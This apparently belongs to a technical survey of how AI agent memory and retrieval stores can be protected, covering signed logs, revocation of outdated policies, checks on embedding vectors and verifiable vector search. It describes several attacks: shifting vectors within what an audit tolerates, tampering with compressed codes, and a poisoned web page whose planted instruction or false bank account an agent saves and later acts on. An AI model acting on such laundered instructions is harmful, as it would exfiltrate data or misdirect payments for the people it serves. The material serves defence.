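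The outside copy protects only entries written before it was made. If the firm sends out a root after every 1,000 writes, an intruder can remove up to 999 recent entries without contradicting the latest root. Certificate Transparency has a similar gap because a log may take up to a fixed maximum time to include a certificate, and a wrongly issued one can stay in use for up to twice that time before anyone can audit it. Anchoring every write is practical for most agent memories. A purchasing assistant might write a few hundred entries a day, while Crosby and Wallach measured 1,750 signed events per second on a single processor core in 2009, and 10,500 when other hardware made the signatures.

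The audits also have to take place. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log operator who knows nobody will check a certain root can tamper freely with the events it covers. Random checks are enough, provided every root has some chance of being chosen.

Sometimes an investigator has a copy of the memory but not the logs. For this case, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) designed a watermark that shows whose system wrote a memory, described in *MEMMARK*. It builds one Merkle tree per session and stores each record's inclusion proof inside the record, next to a signed session root. They tried nine kinds of attack on the memory system A-MEM. After pruning or removal of duplicates, the check reported missing leaves, and the surviving records still verified in full. After edits, it reported failed commitments.

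Many memory systems remove duplicates themselves, so a missing leaf doesn't necessarily mean an attack. Zhang and colleagues leave distinguishing maintenance from tampering to future work. A check that uses only the stored copy also can't detect that the copy is out of date, so an intruder who restores an entire old snapshot, including its signed roots, would pass it.

### Finding the latest version

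The log is append-only, so the May version contains both the March entry and its replacement, and both have valid inclusion proofs. An inclusion proof therefore shows that the firm once wrote "account ending 4471", but not that the firm still pays into that account.

For each retrieved entry, *MemLineage* verifies the signature and inclusion proof, looks up a trust label and formats the text for the prompt. None of these steps checks for a newer version.

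To detect outdated entries, the operator needs a version map, a table that lists the current version for each subject. For the purchasing assistant, one row would read "Harrow Paper, bank account: write 7". When the retriever returns write 5, the read service checks that row and drops the entry because it is no longer current. A firm with a few thousand suppliers can keep the whole map on a separate server.

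A larger map can live in the untrusted store as an authenticated dictionary. In one common design, the write service sorts the rows by subject, builds a second Merkle tree over them and signs its root along with the log's. The store must then return a proof with each answer. It can also prove that a subject has no entry by returning the two neighbouring rows between which the subject would fall. In a separate paper, Crosby and Wallach (2009) develop authenticated dictionaries for data that changes over time, including one whose proofs stay the same size as the dictionary grows.

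The hard part is deciding which entries concern the same subject. Supplier accounts can be matched by the supplier's number in the firm's books, but free-text notes have no such label. A language model therefore has to recognise when a new note replaces an old one, and it may miss this.

### Split views and witnesses

A hosting company that runs the log and signs the roots itself could keep two logs, one with the May update and one without, and show the first to the firm's auditor and the second to the purchasing assistant. Every proof would pass, because each log is consistent with its own earlier roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a split view can evade their auditing mechanisms, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

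If a firm signs its own roots, the hosting company can't invent a second history, but it can keep showing one reader the signed root from April. The write service can counter this by signing a new root every hour, even when nothing has changed, so that the read service can reject any root more than an hour or two old.

Readers can expose a split view by comparing the roots they receive, a practice known as gossip. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the signer cheated. In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients pass on each root as soon as they receive it. A single honest auditor can expose the split if it receives the roots and demands consistency proofs between them.

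With outside witnesses, the comparison becomes routine. A witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one it signed, and readers accept only roots with enough witness signatures. With three witnesses and a requirement of two signatures, a split view works only if at least one witness signs both versions. The witnesses see only hashes, so they learn nothing about the firm's suppliers, but they also can't notice a false account number.

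A private memory may have no outsiders willing to do this. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), which verifies records of chatbot conversations, has a user's own devices compare roots instead. Each question and its answer form a link in a hash chain, and a new branch starts when the user edits an earlier question. The ends of the branches are the leaves of a conversation tree, and the roots of all the conversation trees are the leaves of an account tree. The user and the server both sign the account root. Continuing a conversation replaces a leaf, so an ordinary consistency proof doesn't work, and *VCT* defines which changes are legitimate and how to merge changes from several devices. In the prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage for 21 KB of text. The comparison needs at least two devices that can reach each other without going through the server.

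### Erasing personal data without breaking the log

A contact at Harrow Paper may ask the firm to erase her name and phone number, and data protection law may require the firm to comply. If the log contained the text itself, erasing those details would change a leaf and every hash above it.

The usual solution is to keep the text out of the tree. *MemLineage* computes each leaf from the entry's identifier and signature. To delete an entry, it keeps the original leaf and appends a tombstone, a marker that names the entry and gives a reason for the deletion. The host can then erase the text without invalidating any earlier proofs. If an auditor finds a leaf with neither text nor a tombstone, someone deleted the entry without authorisation.

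A bare hash of personal data can still reveal the data. For example, there are few enough possible phone numbers that a computer can hash them all and find the match. The write service should hash the text together with a long random value and erase both at the same time. *MemLineage* signs a 16-byte random value with each entry, which serves this purpose if the host erases it too. The reason recorded in the tombstone shouldn't repeat the data. The firm's lawyers should judge whether keeping the hash complies with the law.

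The read service also has to act on tombstones. An intruder with an old backup can restore an erased entry, and its signature and inclusion proof will still be valid. If the version map lists the tombstone as the current version, the read service will reject the restored entry.

Crosby and Wallach add flags to the tree so that the log can delete old records in bulk. When a client flags an event as important, every node above it also carries the flag, so a node without a flag has no flagged events below it. The log can discard everything below that node, keep the node's hash and prove to an auditor that it removed no flagged event.

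### Revoked policies in five memory systems

When a new fact contradicts an old one, many agent-memory systems label the old one invalid but keep it, so that someone can later reconstruct what the agent knew at a given time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether such a label keeps the old fact from reaching the agent.

They tested Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee, using the same embedding model and fact-extraction model for all five. They loaded each system with a revoked policy that allowed something harmful and a current policy that forbade it. They then asked an ordinary question, passed the retrieved texts to an agent and let it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The agent saw the texts without their dates or labels, as is common in practice.

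Eight of the nine scenarios concerned policies, such as whether one reviewer can approve a software release or one operator can transfer up to $1,000,000. In the ninth, the outdated record was a direct instruction to grant access. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, ran each scenario ten times.

Shen and colleagues loaded the policies in two ways. In direct insertion, they wrote both records in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the system allowed it. In indirect insertion, they stated in ordinary text that the new policy replaced the old, and the system had to infer the revocation.

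| System | After direct insertion | Revocations recorded after indirect insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy by default | 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Withheld it by default, returned it with the filter switched off | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Had deleted it | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Had deleted it | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Not tested, because its interface can't write a revoked fact | 6 of 9, but applications don't receive the label |

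According to the abstract, no system enforces revocation by default. This is true for indirect insertion, but after direct insertion, mem0's standard filter worked, and langmem and cognee had nothing left to return.

Only two configurations, Graphiti and mem0 with its filter off, returned the revoked policy together with its replacement. Both did so in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and both ranked the revoked policy first. The agents acted unsafely in 358 of 810 trials with Graphiti (44.2%) and 341 of 810 with mem0 (42.1%), or 699 of 1,620 in total (43.1%). Unsafe actions fell to zero when the researchers restricted retrieval to records without a revocation label, which in mem0 required changing a single setting.

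The wording of the test texts may partly explain the ranking. Shen and colleagues say that revoked policies tend to use more absolute wording, which similarity search favours, but they wrote both policies in each scenario themselves.

The 43.1% also averages very different cases. In the four scenarios where the system prompt had no rule about the action, agents acted unsafely in 81.0% of trials, and in 94.4% when deciding whether to send personal data to outside vendors. In the five scenarios where the prompt forbade the action, the rate was 12.9%, and most failures came from one scenario about deleting backups. The rate was 3.9% for the oversized transfer, the case closest to the purchasing assistant. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a rule. Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with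 no sign that more capable models did better.

With indirect insertion, which is closer to normal use, Graphiti's rate without any defence was only 10% (81 of 810). The inserted text stated that the new policy replaced the old one, which may have helped the agents. Zep's rate remained high, at 44.9%.

Instructing the model to ignore outdated facts helped little because nothing in the prompt indicated which fact was outdated. The overall rate after direct insertion fell from 43.1% to 37.2%. A filter on the agent's chosen action lowered it only to 18.1%, even though the researchers gave the filter the revoked texts to compare against.

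### What the guard changed

Shen and colleagues then built a guard that sits between the agent and the memory. It first withholds every record that the memory system has labelled as revoked. Among the rest, it looks for two texts $x$ and $y$ on the same subject that contradict each other. With $W(x)$ as the set of meaningful words in $x$, it treats the subject as the same when

$$\frac{|W(x)\cap W(y)|}{\min(|W(x)|,|W(y)|)}\ge 0.45.$$

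It counts the texts as contradictory if they contain opposite words, entirely different quantities or different numbers of negations. It then withholds the older text. If the dates don't show which is older, it keeps both and reports a conflict. An earlier version used the order of the search results instead of dates. On a system without dates, that version withheld the current policy, kept the revoked one and raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

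After direct insertion, the guard brought unsafe actions to zero, as the simple filter had done, because it reads the same label. Indirect insertion is the more informative test:

| System, indirect insertion | Unsafe trials of 810 without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| mem0, standard setting | 5 (with the label filter) | 0 |
| mem0, filter off | 24 (with the label filter) | 0 |
| Zep | 364 | 315 |
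| cognee | 44 | 53 |
| Graphiti | 81 | 83 |

The guard gave a clear benefit only with mem0, where few trials had gone wrong without it. On Zep it caught 4 of the 14 revoked records. Across all configurations with indirect insertion, it also withheld 22 of 132 current records, or one in six. An operator would do better to have the memory system record revocations reliably and to filter on the label at every read.

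Preferring the newer record can lead the purchasing assistant to use a false account number. If an outside contributor gets "account ending 9902" into memory in June, the guard detects two texts on the same subject with different numbers and withholds the older, genuine one. The same error occurs with a version map if the write service updates it automatically, so a change to a supplier's bank details should take effect in the map only after a person has confirmed it.

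Revoked facts can also return through the agent's own notes. In a further test on Graphiti, the researchers took runs in which an agent had followed the revoked policy and stored its decision as a new record. Later agents read the memory with the label filter on, so they never saw the revoked policy. They still acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs at the next step and 83.1% two steps later, because nothing marked the stored decision as invalid. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories, only 22 of 358 remained active records, and the unsafe-action rates with the filter on were 7.5% and 12.8%.

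Having a second agent review the first offered little protection. Without the filter, reviewers who consulted the same memory chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent had chosen it. A firm that revokes an entry therefore also has to find the later entries that the agent derived from it, which requires a record of where each entry came from.

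## Checking the vectors and the search result

Because the retriever compares vectors and not words, anyone who controls an entry's vector can influence when that entry reaches the prompt. Suppose the firm also buys from Harrow Packaging, whose owner has bribed someone on the team that runs the embedding model. The insider changes no text but slightly shifts the Harrow Packaging entry's vector, so that the entry ranks above Harrow Paper's when the clerk asks to pay Harrow Paper. The write service then tags the entry as usual. Both entries are accurate and current, both tags are valid, and the log is complete, but the assistant may pay the wrong company if it retrieves only the top entry.

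### What a signature over text and vector covers

A tag that covers the vector protects against an intruder who changes the vector in the database. SAG, the framework in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025), stores such a tag, an HMAC over the vector and the text, for each entry in the public part of the knowledge base. It recomputes the HMAC when it initialises a user's session, and if the values differ, it rejects the entry and returns to an earlier state. A change made after initialisation can therefore go unnoticed until the next initialisation.

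One of SAG's two schemes encrypts users' private entries in a chain, where each entry holds the key to the next, and stores a hash beside each entry. The hash covers only the key, so a reader can use it to check the key but not to detect changes to the encrypted vector. AES-CBC, the encryption mode in the security analysis, doesn't detect changes by itself either. A builder who copies this design should add an authentication tag over the encrypted content or use an encryption mode that includes one.

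VectorPin, the signing protocol from *VectorSmuggle*, uses one Ed25519 signature to cover a hash of the source text, the name of the embedding model and a hash of the vector. It counters an attack in which someone with access to the write path hides stolen data in embeddings, with changes small enough that searches still work. Because the signature covers the vector's hash, even the smallest change to the vector after signing makes the check fail.

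The bribed insider acts before the signature, though, so VectorPin's signature would be valid even if the vector didn't encode the text. Detecting the mismatch requires running the model on the text again.

### Why the recomputed vector differs

*Signed but Steerable* studies this problem on offline devices that receive knowledge packs, which are signed bundles of text and precomputed vectors. Publishers include the vectors because small computers embed text slowly. A Raspberry Pi 5 needed about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages.

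Recomputing each vector and checking for an exact match is an unreliable test for tampering, because untampered vectors often fail it. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the processor, the software and how many texts the model processes at once (the batch size). Repeated runs on one machine with the same settings can match exactly. When the researchers changed the batch size in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, or moved from an Intel-type processor to an ARM one, individual coordinates shifted by about $10^{-7}$.

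Lower precision causes much larger differences. Small devices often run models in INT8, which replaces the usual 32-bit numbers (FP32) with 8-bit integers. In the dynamic version that the researchers tested, the scale of those integers depends on the other texts in the batch, so processing the same text in a different batch changed its coordinates by up to 0.03.

Auditors therefore accept a vector if it is close enough to the recomputed one, usually by requiring a minimum cosine similarity $\tau$. An attacker can alter a vector within this tolerance and still pass the check.

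### The margin law

Take a question with vector $q$. Let $\theta_g$ be the angle between $q$ and the entry that ought to come first, and $\theta_c$ the angle between $q$ and the nearest other entry. The question's margin is the difference:

$$m(q)=\theta_c-\theta_g$$

Requiring a cosine of at least $\tau$ means accepting any vector within an angle $\alpha=\arccos\tau$ of the honest one. The attacker does best by turning the nearest competitor straight towards $q$ by the full $\alpha$, because any other direction brings it less close. Its angle to the question falls from $\theta_c$ to $\theta_c-\alpha$, or to zero if $\alpha$ is larger than $\theta_c$. The competitor takes first place if $\theta_c-\alpha<\theta_g$, which is the same as $m(q)<\alpha$. The share of questions that an attacker can hijack in this way is therefore

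$$\mathrm{HR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[m(q)<\arccos\tau\big],$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A cosine threshold of 0.999 allows a vector to turn by about 2.6°. Suppose the clerk's request lies 40° from the Harrow Paper entry and 42° from the Harrow Packaging entry, a margin of 2°. If the insider turns the Harrow Packaging vector 2.5° toward the request, it ranks first at 39.5° and still passes the audit. If the entry had started at 45°, the same turn would have left it in second place. To protect this request, the auditor would have to require a cosine of at least 0.9994.

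The law covers only questions for which the honest vectors put the right entry first. In SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, that was 78% of the answerable questions with the embedding model BGE-M3 and 70% with the smaller MiniLM. The law also treats each question separately, so an exposure of 25% doesn't mean that one tampered store would hijack a quarter of all questions at once. But it assumes that the attacker moves only one vector. If he can also turn the right entry away from the question, he can overcome any margin below $2\alpha$.

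An operator can calculate the exposure from untampered vectors and a log of past questions, without staging an attack. In a simulated attack on 300 questions, the measured exposure matched the calculated one at every tolerance. Since the law follows from geometry, the match mainly confirms that the code is correct.

The table gives the shares for SQuAD. The columns headed "wording unknown" describe an attacker who has seen other questions about the same passage but not the one the user asks.

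| Minimum cosine | Angle | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 (rounding differences between processors) | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.904 (INT8 against FP32) | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

The rates are this high because margins are small. The median margin was 5.2° with BGE-M3 and 7.4° with MiniLM, and between 2.1° and 7.2° on four other collections.

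At the tightest tolerance, the share of questions exposed ranged from zero to 5.5% across the five collections. It was highest in ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments, where 23 of 420 questions were exposed. In 18 of those 23, the competitor was a word-for-word copy of the right document, so swapping the two does no harm. Excluding such copies, at most 1.2% of questions were exposed in any collection.

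The INT8 row comes from a comparison on the Raspberry Pi. The researchers embedded 1,745 passages with MiniLM at both precisions and set the threshold so that about 99.9% of honest vectors would pass. This lowered the threshold to a cosine of 0.904, which allows an angle wider than almost every margin. They measured the threshold only for MiniLM. The BGE-M3 figures in that row use the same threshold, though BGE-M3 might require a different one.

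An auditor who keeps full vectors and recomputes them at the publisher's precision can stay near the top row, where the remaining risk is small. The risk is larger if the auditor uses a lower precision or the database has compressed the vectors.

### Compressed vectors

Many vector databases save memory by storing a short code for each vector. Scalar quantisation replaces each number with the nearest of a fixed set of levels (256 in the SQ8 format, 16 in SQ4). Product quantisation cuts the vector into short pieces and stores the index of the most similar codebook pattern for each piece. Binary codes keep only the sign of each number. These codes only approximate the original vector, so an audit that compares angles has to tolerate the error.

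| Format | Largest honest error | Questions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| SQ8 | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| SQ4 | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 41–47° | 100% |

The ranges cover five collections and two embedding models. To test whether the exposure leads to a working attack, the researchers built a product-quantised index of 57,638 financial documents with FAISS, a widely used search library. For each of 60 randomly chosen questions, they took an irrelevant document ranked between 11th and 60th and replaced parts of its code with codebook patterns that raised its score. They then undid the least useful replacements until the document passed an audit with a tolerance of about 38°. All 60 tampered documents passed, and 25% reached first place (95% confidence interval 16–37%).

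This is far below the 100% in the table, but the two figures measure different things. The law assumes that the attacker starts from the closest competitor and can turn it freely, whereas this attack started from a lower-ranked document and could use only patterns from the codebook. It also used a simple search for the best replacements, so a more careful attacker would probably do better. Even a rate of one quarter rules out this kind of audit as a safeguard.

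### What the attack did to a working assistant

The researchers also ran the attack on a Raspberry Pi 5 with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. For each of 100 answerable questions, they added one entry, an editorial note stating that the collection doesn't contain the requested information. They used the same text every time and assumed it had passed a content review. They changed only the entry's vector, by as much as each audit allowed.

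| Audit | Note among the top three entries | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Cosine of at least 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Cosine of at least 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

Without a vector check, the note reached the top three every time. The attack withheld information by causing refusals rather than planting a false fact, and wrong answers stayed between 11% and 13%. It needed a separately prepared vector for each question.

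The middle row also qualifies the margin law. A tolerance of 0.999 leaves about a quarter of SQuAD questions open to some competing entry, but it almost completely stopped this note because the note is unrelated to the questions and its vector starts far from theirs. The quarter is the more relevant figure for the purchasing assistant, because the vector of an entry about a supplier with a similar name starts close to the request and needs only a small shift.

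### Comparing codes instead of angles

The simplest remedy is for the reader to compute its own vectors from the signed text and throw the publisher's away. The shipped vectors then have no influence on the search. For a store that someone else fills with compressed codes, *Signed but Steerable* proposes a check that works on the codes themselves:

1. The verifier embeds the text and converts the result into a code with the store's own codebook or levels.
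2. It marks each position where its own value lies so close to a boundary between two codes that rounding could have tipped it over.
3. It accepts the stored code if every position matches its own, or shows the neighbouring code at a marked position.
4. It overwrites the stored code with its own.

Suppose the levels in one position are 0.01 apart, so the boundary between codes 12 and 13 is at 0.125. The publisher's computer gets 0.1250001 and stores 13, while the verifier gets 0.1249999 and would store 12. The verifier's value is within $3\times10^{-7}$ of the boundary, so it accepts the 13 and changes it to 12. If the verifier had computed 0.1213, it would have rejected a 13. The verifier has to judge closeness from its own value, because otherwise a dishonest publisher could claim any position was borderline.

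The researchers tested this with four compute backends on a desktop, an Apple laptop and the Raspberry Pi. Requiring an exact match, with no allowance for borderline cases, rejected about 9% of honest BGE-M3 vectors in SQ8 and about 1% of MiniLM vectors. With an allowance of $3\times10^{-6}$ for BGE-M3 and $3\times10^{-7}$ for MiniLM, the check accepted every honest vector. Product-quantised and binary formats, on which an audit by angle fails, were the easiest to check by code. They needed little or no allowance because few values fall near a boundary when the codes are coarse.

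If the verifier stops after step 3, an attacker can still choose between two codes at each borderline position. At these settings, this choice let the attacker hijack at most 0.16% of questions. Step 4 removes the choice. The full check caught all 60 tampered documents on the FAISS index.

A verifier that overwrites everything would get the same search results without the comparison, but it would repair tampered codes without anyone finding out. With the comparison, a mismatch raises an alarm, and the signature on the entry shows whose vectors to investigate.

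### What the check costs and where it stops

Nearly all of the computation is embedding the text again. On the Raspberry Pi, embedding the 1,745 passages took 73 seconds in FP32 and 42 seconds in INT8. Checking eight entries per second while the language model generated an answer slowed the model by 23–31%, so the device should check entries when it is idle. An Apple M2 laptop embedded the 57,638 financial documents with MiniLM in 106 seconds on its graphics processor. At that rate, a million documents would take about half an hour. BGE-M3 took 462 seconds for 5,000 documents, so a million would take about a day.

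These times suit a check at import and periodic audits after that, but not a check on every search. For an agent that writes a few hundred short entries a day, even a daily audit of new entries takes little time. The recomputation should run under a different account from the write service, or the bribed insider could tamper with both.

The check relies on a trustworthy codebook, so the verifier must not take it from the party whose codes it is checking. The signed record should include the exact model version, the length at which the software cuts off long texts, and other settings that affect the numbers. The allowance for rounding comes from measurements on three platforms, and an operator needs to remeasure it after changing the model, software or hardware.

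The experiments covered two embedding models, English text and flat indexes, in which the search compares the question with every entry. Large databases usually add a structure that lets a search skip most entries. If that structure sorts entries into groups, a verifier can recompute an entry's group from its text in the same way. But many databases link each entry to some of its neighbours and search by following the links. An entry's text alone doesn't determine these links, so an attacker could cut the entry off from the rest without changing its text or vector, and recomputing vectors would not reveal it. The researchers leave this problem open. They work for a company that develops commercial software in this area, and they have released their code and data, so others can check the results.

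### Did the host return the right entries?

If the firm rents its vector search, the host can leave Harrow Paper out of a result without changing the store. Even without intending fraud, the host might do this because searching fewer entries saves money. Inclusion proofs wouldn't reveal the omission, since they cover only the entries the host returns.

Most large databases use approximate search, which examines a small part of the store and usually finds good matches but doesn't guarantee the nearest entries. The two systems below therefore prove only that the host ran an agreed search procedure on an agreed version of the data. The proof can be valid even if the procedure missed one of the nearest entries.

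Both also start from the question's vector. The client should compute this vector itself, because letting the host embed the question gives the host another way to manipulate the result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs over a fixed snapshot

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a client that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the data behind it. Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, apply it to hosts that search private collections such as patent databases or paid news archives, which they can't hand over to prove their honesty. The host first publishes a commitment to a snapshot of its database, consisting of a Merkle root over the entries and a hash of the codebook. The database sorts its entries into lists, each with a central vector, and stores product-quantised codes. Every search then follows five steps:

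1. Measure the distance from the question to the centre of every list.
2. Choose a fixed number of the nearest lists.
3. For each chosen list, compute a table of distances between the question and the codebook patterns.
4. Score every entry in those lists by adding up values from the table.
5. Return the $k$ entries with the smallest distances.

The client gets the results immediately. If it challenges them, the host produces a proof that running these steps on the committed snapshot gives exactly those results. A host that searched fewer lists, favoured a sponsor or used an older snapshot can't produce this proof.

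The difficulty lies in the cost of sorting. A proof system turns the computation into a fixed set of equations, and sorting inside those equations takes a great many of them. V3DB lets the host sort outside the proof and checks the outcome. To show that a sorted list $y_1,\dots,y_L$ contains the same values as the original $x_1,\dots,x_L$, the proof tests whether

$$\prod_{i=1}^{L}(r-x_i)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}(r-y_i)$$

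for a random number $r$. If the lists contain different values, the two products almost certainly differ. The proof then needs to confirm only that the first $k$ distances are in order and that none of the others is smaller. On the larger of the two databases in the table, this and a similar shortcut for the table look-ups cut the proving time from 527 seconds to 24.

| Database capacity | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Memory for proving |
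|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 entries | 0.79 s | 144 kB | 7.6 ms | 11 GiB |
| 65,536 entries | 24.2 s | 249 kB | 10.8 ms | 447 GiB |

These tests ran on a server with 256 processor cores and 1 TiB of memory. Proving time depends more on the work per search than on the size of the database. For a million image descriptors of 128 numbers each, proving took 6.4 seconds with a setting tuned to reduce proving work, because it searched only 8 lists per query, compared with 64 in the second row of the table. With 960 numbers per vector, which is closer to the length of modern text embeddings, the tuned setting took 13.4 seconds and the most thorough setting took 264 seconds.

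Settings that reduce the compute needed for proofs also make the search less accurate. With the tuned settings, the true nearest entry was among the 100 results for 87% of questions on the shorter vectors, but only 42% on the longer ones. The more thorough settings raised this to 96% and 52%. The proof system doesn't cause the misses, since an ordinary version of the same search scored about the same. But a client who takes a valid proof as evidence that nothing relevant is missing would be wrong for more than half the questions on the longer vectors with the tuned settings.

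The commitment also doesn't prove that the snapshot's contents are correct. The host builds the snapshot, so it can leave out an entry or insert a steered vector before publishing the root, and every later proof will still be valid. If the client's own data is in the store, the client should check the entries and codes before accepting the root. Each update requires a new snapshot, and preparing one for a million entries took between 39 seconds and 76 minutes. V3DB therefore suits a document collection with scheduled releases better than agent memory that changes after every session.

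### Replaying a search through a graph

If the firm owns the data and rents only the search, the host has no data to hide from the firm, and a method that needs less computation works. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VIDA, a system for databases that link each entry to its neighbours. The owner builds this graph, signs a root that covers its entries and links, and gives the graph to the host. A search starts at a fixed entry and repeatedly moves to the neighbours closest to the question.

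In the simple version of this idea, the host returns every entry it visited, along with the links and Merkle proofs, and the client repeats the search on this small piece of the graph. If the host has left out an entry that the search needs, the client finds the gap and rejects the answer. But the reply is large because it includes a full vector for each visited entry. On a collection of 999,000 texts with 3,072 numbers per vector, the reply was 78 MB, and 93% of that was vectors.

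VIDA avoids sending them. The distance between an entry $x$ and the question $q$ depends on three quantities:

$$\|x-q\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|q\|^2-2\langle x,q\rangle$$

The owner signs the length $\|x\|$ in advance and the client knows $q$, so the client needs only the inner product $\langle x,q\rangle$ from the host. The owner also signs a commitment to each vector, a short value that fixes the vector without containing it. This lets the host prove that its claimed inner product is correct for the committed vector. The host multiplies each visited entry's claim by a different power of a random number and combines them into one proof. VIDA also arranges the Merkle tree along the links of the graph, so entries visited together share most of their hashes.

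On the same collection, with 100 results per search and a mobile connection of 40 megabits per second, VIDA took 0.63 seconds in total for the search, the proof, the transfer and the client's verification. ANNProof, an earlier system that sends the vectors, took 16.7 seconds. On a connection of 1,000 megabits per second, VIDA took about half a second, so proving and verifying together take at most that long. The small difference between the two connections implies a proof of about half a megabyte. The tests included collections of up to 200 million vectors.

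Those measurements favour VIDA because each search returned many results. A RAG system usually retrieves ten entries or fewer. When searches returned ten results and aimed to find 75% of the true nearest entries, a version of ANNProof that uses compressed vectors to rule out distant entries took 118 milliseconds, while the matching version of VIDA took 242. ANNProof, the simpler system, was faster for both 10 and 25 results at every target up to 90%, so a builder should try it first unless the client has a slow connection.

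Zhou and colleagues assume that the owner is honest. In VIDA, the signed root covers the links, so the host can't cut Harrow Paper off from the rest of the graph. But an insider at the firm who builds the graph can do so before signing, and the replay will then repeat a search that never reaches the entry. The signed structure, which the owner builds in advance, also took 5.5 times as long to build as ANNProof's and was more than twice as large.

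### When to ask for a proof

The purchasing assistant doesn't need either system. Vectors for 5,000 suppliers, with 1,536 four-byte numbers each, take about 31 MB. The firm can keep them on its own server and compare the question's vector with all of them in milliseconds. This also finds the true nearest entries, not approximate ones. A firm with a few hundred thousand entries can often do the same.

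A proof with every search is practical for a larger store that the firm owns but someone else hosts. The proof adds a few tenths of a second, while the language model takes several seconds to write its answer. However, the host will charge more for the extra computation, and the owner has to sign a new root whenever the store changes.

When the host's data is private, the client must rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which are too slow to demand for every search. At 6.4 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 searches a day would occupy the 256-core server for almost 18 hours. Qiu and colleagues therefore designed V3DB for audits on demand, in which the host proves only the results that a client disputes. Proving a graph search takes even longer, about 26 seconds on a million entries with a system called zkRAG, according to Zhou and colleagues.

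A client can't dispute an omission it doesn't notice, so it should also challenge some searches at random. If the host cheats on a share $f$ of searches and the client checks $n$ of them, the chance of catching at least one false result is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ at 1% and $n$ at 300, this is 95%. Random checks work well against a host that often returns incorrect results, but offer little protection against one that hides a single entry once. The client should therefore require a proof for every search that leads to a payment or another action that is hard to undo.

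The host must not know in advance which searches the client will check. It should sign each reply together with the question's vector and the snapshot's root, so that it can't later claim to have returned something else. V3DB can't force a host to produce a proof, so the contract should set a deadline and count a missing proof as a failed check.

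## Entries that are validly signed but poisoned

In June the purchasing assistant looks up Harrow Paper's delivery times and opens a web page that an attacker has prepared. The page lists the delivery times along with a false claim that Harrow Paper has changed banks and now uses an account ending in 9902. At the end of the session the assistant summarises what it has learned and saves the sentence "Harrow Paper: new account, ending 9902." The write service tags the entry and adds it to the log. Nobody has tampered with the store, so all the checks pass. The tag is valid, the log is complete and the vector matches the text. If the version map updates automatically, the false entry is also the current one.

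*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering, because the attacker's text loses the marks of its untrusted origin but keeps its effect. In Louck's example, a web page tells an agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent rewrites this as a note in its own words. Weeks later a user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the list. A trusted tool can also launder a claim, as when an accounting program returns a comment that the attacker typed on an invoice. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm each other.

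### The claim that signed embeddings eliminate poisoning

Mostafavi proposes signing each vector together with a hash of its text, the time and the author's identity "to eliminate RAG database poisoning". When the agent retrieves entries, its memory controller discards any vector that is unsigned or has been modified.

Signing entries protects against an intruder who inserts rows directly into the database. It doesn't protect against a poisoned web page that the agent summarises, because the write service signs that summary like any other. It also fails against *PoisonedRAG*, one of the attacks Mostafavi lists, if the operator signs every public document they collect. In Sharma's tests, attacks with validly tagged entries succeeded about as often as attacks on a system with no defence.

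A signature would prove more if the signer read and approved each text first. Such review is realistic for a catalogue with monthly releases, but not for an agent that saves hundreds of notes a day.

Automatically inspecting the text can't guarantee that poisoned entries are caught either. Sharma argues that for any fixed filtering rule, someone can write a fluent, relevant and false entry that passes. The proof assumes that such an entry exists for every question, which is much of what it sets out to show. It also rules out only a guarantee, so a filter can still catch many attacks. But the argument explains why several designs record where an entry came from instead of judging its text.

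### Recording what an entry came from

In addition to the signatures and the Merkle log, *MemLineage* keeps lineage, a record of the earlier entries and sources from which the agent derived each new entry. It sorts sources into three classes. Users' requests are trusted, as are entries that the software saves on a user's explicit instruction. Results from audited tools are semi-trusted. Web pages, third-party documents and messages from agents outside the operator's control are external.

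Each entry carries a number from 0 to 3, and a higher number means less trust:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted |
| 1 | Derived from trusted entries |
| 2 | Derived from untrusted entries |
| 3 | External |

The signature covers this number, so an intruder can't relabel an entry. Semi-trusted tool results have no level of their own, so the operator has to decide which level to give them. This decision matters a great deal for the purchasing assistant, because anybody can send an e-mail, even if the mail tool is well audited.

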